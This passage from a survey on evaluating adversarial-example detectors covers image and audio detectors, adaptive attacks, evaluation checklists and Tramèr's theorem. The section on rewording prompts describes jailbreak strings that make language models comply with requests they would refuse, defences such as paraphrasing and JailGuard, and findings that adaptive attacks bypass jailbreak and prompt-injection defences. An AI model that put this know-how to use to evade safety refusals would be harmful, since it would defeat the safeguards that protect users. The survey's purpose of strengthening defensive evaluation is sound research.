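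Yang and colleagues also tested the detector against adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and altering the halves separately and joining them failed. Optimising the whole recording and its first half together did better. When the defender also cut the recording at the halfway point, the detector's AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on the measure used to compare transcripts. When the defender instead picked a random cut and the attacker prepared for three different ones, the AUC was between 0.64 and 0.83. They concluded that the detector resisted adaptive attacks, especially with a random cut.

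Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in these tests because the attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, when they should always succeed eventually. They implemented the joint attack themselves and always optimised the first part of the recording to match the start of the target phrase. Matching it to the recogniser's current transcript would have made the attack's two aims conflict, since that transcript keeps changing during the search. To handle a cut at a random point, they optimised for cuts at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording at once.

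This attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time. The median largest change was 46, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser, so the detector made the attack only about 12% noisier. Tramèr and colleagues could not determine what had gone wrong in the original attack because its code was not public. Their result is much closer to the image results than to those for Mel reconstruction. It is also a reason to treat the distortions in the WaveGuard experiments as upper limits, because here too the designers' own attack was too weak.

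### Rewording a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. By adding certain strings of tokens to a prompt, attackers can make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) considers two ways to simplify the input. Paraphrasing uses a model to reword the prompt before the main model answers it. Retokenization keeps the text the same but splits some tokens into smaller ones, so "keyboard" might become "key" and "board". The idea is that an attack depends on particular combinations of tokens, while ordinary text keeps its meaning when the tokens change.

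On Guanaco-7B, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of a static attack from 96% to 33%. The model complied with 31% of the same requests without any attack, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect. But because the attack was static, this result doesn't show whether an attacker could find a prompt that still works after paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing is a filter rather than a detector, since the model answers only the reworded prompt. It may also change legitimate users' prompts in unexpected ways. *JailGuard* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a detector that is closer to feature squeezing. The detector makes several altered copies of a prompt, collects the model's response to each, and raises an alarm if the responses differ too much in meaning. It uses 18 kinds of alteration for text and images, 16 of them random and two guided by the meaning of the input. Zhang and Zhang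 found that the choice of alteration strongly affects which attacks the detector catches, so the standard version combines several.

A model can give two harmless answers in quite different words, so the detector has to judge whether they mean the same thing. It has no equivalent of the L1 score between two lists of probabilities for this comparison. To evade the detector, an attacker would need a prompt that produces consistent answers across many random alterations, as in the attacks on randomised image defences.

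The attacker's search is also harder in text, because a token can't change by a small amount the way a pixel can move by 0.01, so the attacker can't simply follow a gradient in small steps. The search is not ruled out, however. Tramèr and colleagues note that gradient-free methods can work when a defence is difficult to differentiate.

Text also lacks a natural perturbation budget. Adding the word "not" is a tiny edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. An attacker who writes the whole prompt may have no original to stay close to, so there would be no baseline for the distortion limit that defenders of feature squeezing considered essential for images.

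*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks (prompts that override a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). This general finding is a reason for caution about paraphrasing and JailGuard, but each still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

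## What should an evaluation show before its detection rate is believed?

A detection rate covers only the attacks that were tried, but Athalye and colleagues say that a defence must also withstand future attacks. No experiment can test every attack. Researchers can instead make a claim that an experiment could refute, and then do their best to refute it. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the fullest guide to doing this, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) collect the mistakes that undermined earlier evaluations. They warn readers not to follow their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, does not satisfy them all.

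### Before the attack

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, what they know and how far they may change the input. For an input-squeezing detector, the attacker wants a single input that evades the detector and makes the classifier output either a chosen class or any wrong one. The limit on changes needs a norm and a number. Without these details nobody can refute the claim, because the designers can dismiss any successful attack as too strong. But if the designers claim robustness only up to an L2 distance of 1.5, an attack that needs a distance of 3 is useful research but doesn't break the defence.

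Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows how the defence works. They allow the defender a small secret, much like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. A rounding cutoff that changes at random for every image qualifies, but one chosen once at installation might not, because an attacker could submit images in slightly different shades and see which ones the detector rejects.

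The designers should then fix the detector and its threshold before the final attack, because in practice the attacker moves last. Suppose an attack stops as soon as an image's score drops below a threshold of 1.0, and all its images score between 0.9 and 1.0. If the designers then lower the threshold to 0.9, they catch them all, but an attacker who knew the new threshold might have needed only a few more steps to evade it. The MNIST rerun by Xu and colleagues had a similar weakness, because they tightened the threshold but kept the old attack settings.

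Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the detection rate and the false-positive rate change together as the threshold moves. If an evaluation uses the same adversarial images for every point on the curve, most points describe an attack made for a different threshold. A fairer curve needs a new attack for each threshold, or one attack that pushes the detector's score as low as it can.

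An evaluation should report the false-positive rate with every detection rate, because a detector that rejects everything catches every attack. The false-positive rate should be measured on legitimate images that were not used to set the threshold. *Provable Adversarial Detection* sets its threshold for feature squeezing on training data. Networks are often more confident on images they trained on, so the false-positive rate may be higher on new images. Carlini and colleagues add that some systems may reject adversarial images but must still classify harmless noisy ones, so these systems need a separate test with random noise.

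### Counting the successes

The main result should be the joint success rate over all attempts. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a stricter measure that also covers mistakes on legitimate images. A detector is robust on an image if it accepts the original with the right label and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. Where a paper gives only separate rates, they still provide a lower limit:

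robust accuracy with detection ≥ accuracy − false-positive rate − share of attacks missed.

For example, if a network is 95% accurate and its detector rejects 5% of legitimate images and misses 10% of attacks, the combined system is robust on at least 80% of images. The figure may be higher, because the three kinds of error can fall on the same images. The calculation holds only if the attack was the strongest possible.

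Sample size matters too. If an attack fails on all 50 images tested, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails on all of 1,000 images, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

When researchers run several attacks, they should keep the strongest result for each image instead of averaging over the attacks. Suppose three attacks start from the same ten images:

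| Attack | Images with joint success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| C | 7, 8 | 20% |
| Average of the three | | 33% |
| At least one attack | 1 to 8 | 80% |

An attacker with a copy of the detector can run all three and submit whichever image works, so the detector withstands attack on only two images in ten. Reporting the strongest single attack would still halve the true rate. In symbols, let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a achieves joint success from image x, and 0 otherwise. With n images, the figure to report is

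(1/n) Σₓ maxₐ s(a, x), not maxₐ (1/n) Σₓ s(a, x).

An attack may get past a randomised detector by luck, so after choosing the best image for each starting point, researchers should test that image again on fresh random draws.

The attacks also have to differ from one another. BIM and PGD are nearly the same method, so getting similar results from both adds little evidence. Each attack also needs tuning. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers proposing new attacks usually compare them with older ones under different settings and amounts of computation, which makes the comparisons too optimistic. A detector's designers can make the opposite mistake and give every attack too little computation.

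A plot of joint success against the perturbation budget shows where a detector's protection ends. For 1-bit rounding on MNIST, a single result at an L∞ limit of 0.3 would not show what happens just above 0.5, where the attacker can move every pixel across the cutoff. A second plot should show success against the confidence margin κ. Sharma and Chen's attacks on the same MNIST detector failed completely at κ = 10 but almost always succeeded at κ = 40.

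Finally, the designers should publish their code and the exact trained network they tested. Carlini and colleagues report that in the study of the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. Published code can also stop working. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to run the defences from 211 papers with public code and succeeded for only 46. The others often failed because they depended on outdated libraries. They stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong, but it does make them much harder to check.

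### Signs that the attack is at fault

A failed attack may mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is weak. Several simple checks help to tell these apart.

With unlimited distortion, an attack should succeed every time, because the attacker could replace the image with a legitimate picture of something else that the detector accepts. The MNIST rerun fails this check, so its success rates measure how well the attack searched. For unlimited attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion needed instead of the success rate.

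Some results are impossible even when the attacker's changes are bounded. Sabre's high accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.5 is one example, because an attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same plain grey picture. A detector can do better than a classifier at that budget because it can reject the grey picture. The limit for a detector is a budget of 1, at which the attacker can substitute any image.

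A larger budget should not lower an attack's success rate, and an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays the same. If it rises, the first attack stopped too early. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, gradient attacks generally stop improving within 100 or 1,000 steps. Starting from about ten random points near the original also helps. An attack that takes the detector into account should do at least as well as one that ignores it. If it does worse, its loss or weight is poorly chosen, as in some of the *TriScore* runs.

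Attacks that use less information provide another check. A gradient-free attack uses only the system's outputs and searches by trial and error. A transfer attack uses images made for a different network. Both should succeed less often than an attack that uses the detector's own gradients. If they succeed more often, the gradients are probably misleading. Results should be compared image by image, because a gradient attack can have a higher average success rate and still fail on images where a gradient-free attack succeeds.

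This check is weaker for randomised detectors, because randomness also disrupts gradient-free attacks. Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the random choice at one value. If the attack still fails, something other than the randomness is stopping it. Once the attack works, researchers can gradually restore the randomness to measure how much protection it adds. They can also remove the detector and confirm that the same code fools the network on its own.

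Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned six common faults into automatic tests:

| Fault | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or the calculation crashes | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | EOT |
| Discarded success | The final image fails, but an earlier one in the same search worked | Keep the best image |
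| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still bring at least 1% of the total fall in loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Wrong target | The image beats a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Include every component in the loss |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with unlimited distortion | Change the loss |

An attack can find a successful adversarial example during its search, then discard it and return a later one that fails. This flaw was a new finding, and it affected the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries. It matters especially for detectors because a search that alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detector can briefly achieve both and then lose one, so the code should check for joint success after every step.

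Pintor and colleagues used the tests to repair evaluations of two detectors on 100 images each. The first was part of the detector by Hu and colleagues. The original attack, whose steps shrank with the gradient, left 77% accuracy after 50 steps. With 100 steps of a proper size, accuracy fell to 1%. The second, Deep Neural Rejection, adds a class for suspicious images. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 3% after they gave the attack more steps and kept it from getting trapped in that class.

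AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, cut the first detector's accuracy to 3% with the cross-entropy loss but left it at 68% with another standard loss. Someone who tried only the second loss could have mistaken a broken detector for a fairly strong one.

Pintor and colleagues compare their approach to software testing, which finds known kinds of bug but can't prove that none remain. On the k-winners-take-all defence, their repaired attack reduced accuracy to 9%, but Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced it to 0%. The repaired attack still showed two of the warning signs, so the tests correctly indicated that it could be improved. But an attack with no warning signs may still be weaker than the best one.

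### What a robust detector would imply

The checks so far require running an attack, but a reader can use a theorem to judge a claim without running anything. Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that is robust within a distance ε can build a classifier that is robust within ε/2.

Given an image z, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts and returns that image's label, or guesses if it finds none.

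To prove the theorem, let x be an original image with correct label y, and suppose the detector is robust on x within ε. By the definition above, the detector accepts x with label y, and every image it accepts within ε of x also gets label y. Now suppose an attacker changes x into an image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε/2, where d is the distance.

If the detector accepts z, the label is y, because z is within ε of x.

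If the detector rejects z, the search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted image z′, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So z′ is also within ε of x, and its label must be y. The classifier is right in both cases, so it is robust within ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust within ε.

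A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose x is at 0 and ε is 0.4. The detector answers "cat" between −0.1 and 0.1, answers "dog" beyond 0.4, and rejects everything between 0.1 and 0.4. If the attacker moves the image to 0.2, the classifier searches from 0 to 0.4 and the only answer it finds is "cat". If the attacker could move the image to 0.25, the search would extend to 0.45 and might return "dog".

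Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier gives a different label to some other image within ε/2 of it. Its accuracy on unaltered images drops to the classifier's accuracy under attack, because it also rejects legitimate images close to a class boundary.

The classifier in the theorem is usually too slow to run. With ε at 8/255, it has to search all the images within 4/255 of its input. Each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can then take up to nine levels, which gives up to about 10^2931 images. Gradient descent could search much faster for an image that the detector accepts, but it might miss one that exists, and then the proof no longer applies.

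Even so, the theorem is useful for spotting implausible claims. The slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and researchers don't know how to gain robustness just by computing longer at test time. Tramèr notes that adversarially trained networks can already reach 100% accuracy on attacked training images. They are less accurate on new images, which suggests that they lack data more than computation. A claim of 90% robustness with detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% without detection at 4/255. The best classifier Tramèr knew of, trained without extra data, reached about 79%.

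He applied this test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier well beyond the best available. The table gives five of his comparisons:

| Detector and data | Budget ε | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
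| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth, CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

The entry for feature squeezing looks too high. The ImageNet network of Xu and colleagues classified 68.36% of photographs correctly, and the detector rejected 8.33% of legitimate ones. The formula for the lower limit gives 60% if the detector misses nothing, and about 51.5% if we include the 8.5% of next-class CW L2 images that it missed. The case against feature squeezing rests more on the attacks that beat it than on this comparison.

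Roth and colleagues' detector passes the test, since its claimed performance was below what the best classifier could achieve, but Tramèr and colleagues found an attack that it never caught. The theorem can therefore help identify suspicious claims, but a claim that passes may still be wrong.

Tramèr also treats results against fixed attacks as claims about every attack within the budget. A claim to catch only certain attacks doesn't imply a better classifier, but most of the papers he examined claimed more than that. He considers the comparison less meaningful for defences with mathematical guarantees, because extra computation could plausibly produce better certified classifiers. Even so, the published results fit the theorem closely. The certified classifier he cites was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and the certified detector on 37% at 8/255.

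### Recent detectors against these standards

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) proposes a detector closely related to feature squeezing. One network receives the image, and a second, retrained on compressed images, receives a JPEG2000 copy. For each network, the detector lists the distances between the image's internal features and those typical of each class. The score is the L2 distance between the two lists. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 97.8% to 100% of images from each of seven attacks.

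All seven attacks were standard, and none included the detector in its objective. The paper gives a budget only for FGSM, which changed each value by 0.02. Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold just above the scores of all 10,000 clean test images, so the false-positive rate on those images is necessarily zero. With so many images, the rate on similar new ones should also be very low. But they also chose the threshold to give good results on the adversarial images, so it depends on the attacks they tested.

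The detection rates count every altered image, whether or not it fooled the network. After the FGSM attack, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 62.72% of images correctly, yet the detector flagged every altered image. The detector may therefore respond to small disturbances in general. A test with random noise of the same size would show whether it also rejects harmless images.

The comparison with feature squeezing also has problems. Most of the paper's figures for feature squeezing match the 2018 results, which were measured on other networks at a false-positive rate of about 5% to 8%. The exception is FGSM on ImageNet, where the paper lists 99.6% detection but Xu and colleagues measured 43.4%.

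If the detector caught every attack within 0.02, with no false alarms, its robust accuracy would equal the network's ordinary accuracy, which the paper gives as both 85.63% and 91.39%. Tramèr's theorem would then imply a classifier with the same accuracy within half that distance, 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. The implied classifier would therefore beat them, by a little or a lot depending on which accuracy is right, and a test with FGSM alone is very weak evidence for that.

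An adaptive attack on this detector could use BPDA for the compression and EOT for the random noise. The score uses a rank-based statistical test, which has no useful gradient, but an attacker could avoid differentiating it by making the features in both networks match those of a legitimate image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues beat other detectors that way. It is an open question whether this would work here within a small budget.

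*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) detects adversarial images without using the classifier it protects. It computes 51 measurements of the image, such as how much of its energy lies in high frequencies and which way its edges run, and passes them to a separate small classifier. Accuracy was 97.8% to 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differed. The adversarial images came from the FGSM, PGD and CW attacks and from the DAmageNet collection.

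The second range is useful evidence that the detector isn't specific to one attack, but it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker who keeps the 51 measurements normal. Even a 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, so for very small changes such an attacker has at least 3,021 independent directions that leave all 51 measurements unchanged. Larger changes would need corrections along the way, and some measurements, such as counts of edges by direction, would need smooth approximations. An evaluation of FeatureLens should include such an attack and report the false-positive rate separately from overall accuracy.

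*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* covers images unlike the training data, adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications. Good results on unfamiliar images and ordinary misclassifications, which nobody has optimised to get a high confidence score, are weak evidence that the method detects adversarial images. A relevant test would attack the score itself, through every layer that contributes to it. The paper cites the attack by He and colleagues, which is a natural model for such a test.

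*GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector built for one network to work with another, states that researchers must also evaluate detectors against attacks that account for the detector. When a detector moves between networks, the attack, the threshold and the false-positive rate all need retesting on the second network, because settings that work well on one network can fail on another, as the feature-squeezing experiments showed.

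### Can software design the attack?

Designing an adaptive attack takes skill and time, so an automatic method would make good evaluations far more common. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020, however, that adaptive attacks can't be automated. For each of their own attacks, they first read the paper and code to find reasons the defence might fail. They then built a loss function that gradient descent might be able to optimise, ran the attack, and repeated the process using what they had learned.

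A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) automated part of this in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They observed that most adaptive attacks combine the same building blocks, and wrote a program that searches through the combinations. They compared it with AutoAttack, a standard set of fixed attacks, on 24 defences. The search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples for ten of the defences, and did about as well or slightly better on the rest. But it can only combine building blocks that people have supplied.

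Language models can write new code for each defence. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark gives an AI agent the code of an image defence and 1,000 images, which the agent must alter within an L∞ limit of 8/255, or 0.3 on MNIST. It covers 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones written as exercises. The agent first gets the defence running, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally runs a full attack. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its normal level.

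An AI agent's failure to break a defence is poor evidence that the defence is robust. In the first version of the study, the best agent on research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Of its 40 failures, 20 came at the first stage, before any attack had begun, and another nine came when it tried to obtain a gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for version 1 of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

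The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations, and several agents together broke 37%, compared with 87% of the exercises. Published attacks exist for some of these defences, so the models may have seen them in training, but in the first version, giving the agent the earlier attack paper made little difference.

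These results cover models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may well do better. In language-model security, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, and proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing defences.

The claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated is now too strong for at least some defences, though a weaker version still holds for the 63% of research implementations that no agent in the benchmark broke. Automated attacks cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the first version of the study, so designers have little reason not to run one as a first test. If the attack succeeds within the stated budget, and the attacked code matches the published defence, the defence's claim is wrong. If it fails, a person still has to find out why.

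### Weaker attackers and static tests

Some researchers object that this standard assumes an unrealistic attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues, from industry and academia, write that "real attackers don't compute gradients." *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to make a real-world attack.

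*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the system isn't built to answer their queries. They also can't change the traffic freely, because its measured features depend on one another. The paper considers simple blind changes a more practical threat and concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this setting.

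This is a good reason to choose a different threat model for such systems. Carlini and colleagues say that a test of a spam filter whose attackers can't reach the model should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car. But an attacker without gradients can still adapt. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. An attacker could do the same to an input-squeezing detector by watching which images it accepts. A realistic evaluation would allow for an attacker who knows about the detector, limit the number of queries, and count joint success.

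The lack of known adaptive attacks outside research is weak evidence that they don't happen, because the victim usually sees only the input, which rarely reveals how it was made. On colour images, feature squeezing can also fail against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. FGSM, which needs only the network's gradients, fooled the network and evaded the detector in about two thirds of CIFAR-10 attempts.

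Worst-case testing is also useful outside security. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas an attacker searches for it directly. Gradient attacks are therefore useful for learning how badly a network can fail, even if no real attacker ever uses them.

Static tests can still refute a defence, since a detector that misses attacks that ignore it will not stop better ones. Carlini and Wagner included an attacker with no knowledge of the detector for that purpose. They later regretted not making this clear, because other researchers cited their paper to justify testing only against such an attacker. Static tests also help explain which kinds of change each squeezer removes.

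A static test can also support a narrow claim about existing tools. If most of a website's attackers download a public attack program and run it unchanged, the operator benefits from a detector that catches that program's output. The claim should name the program, its settings and the false-positive rate. The claim also needs regular retesting, because an attacker can raise κ in a Carlini/Wagner attack by changing one number.
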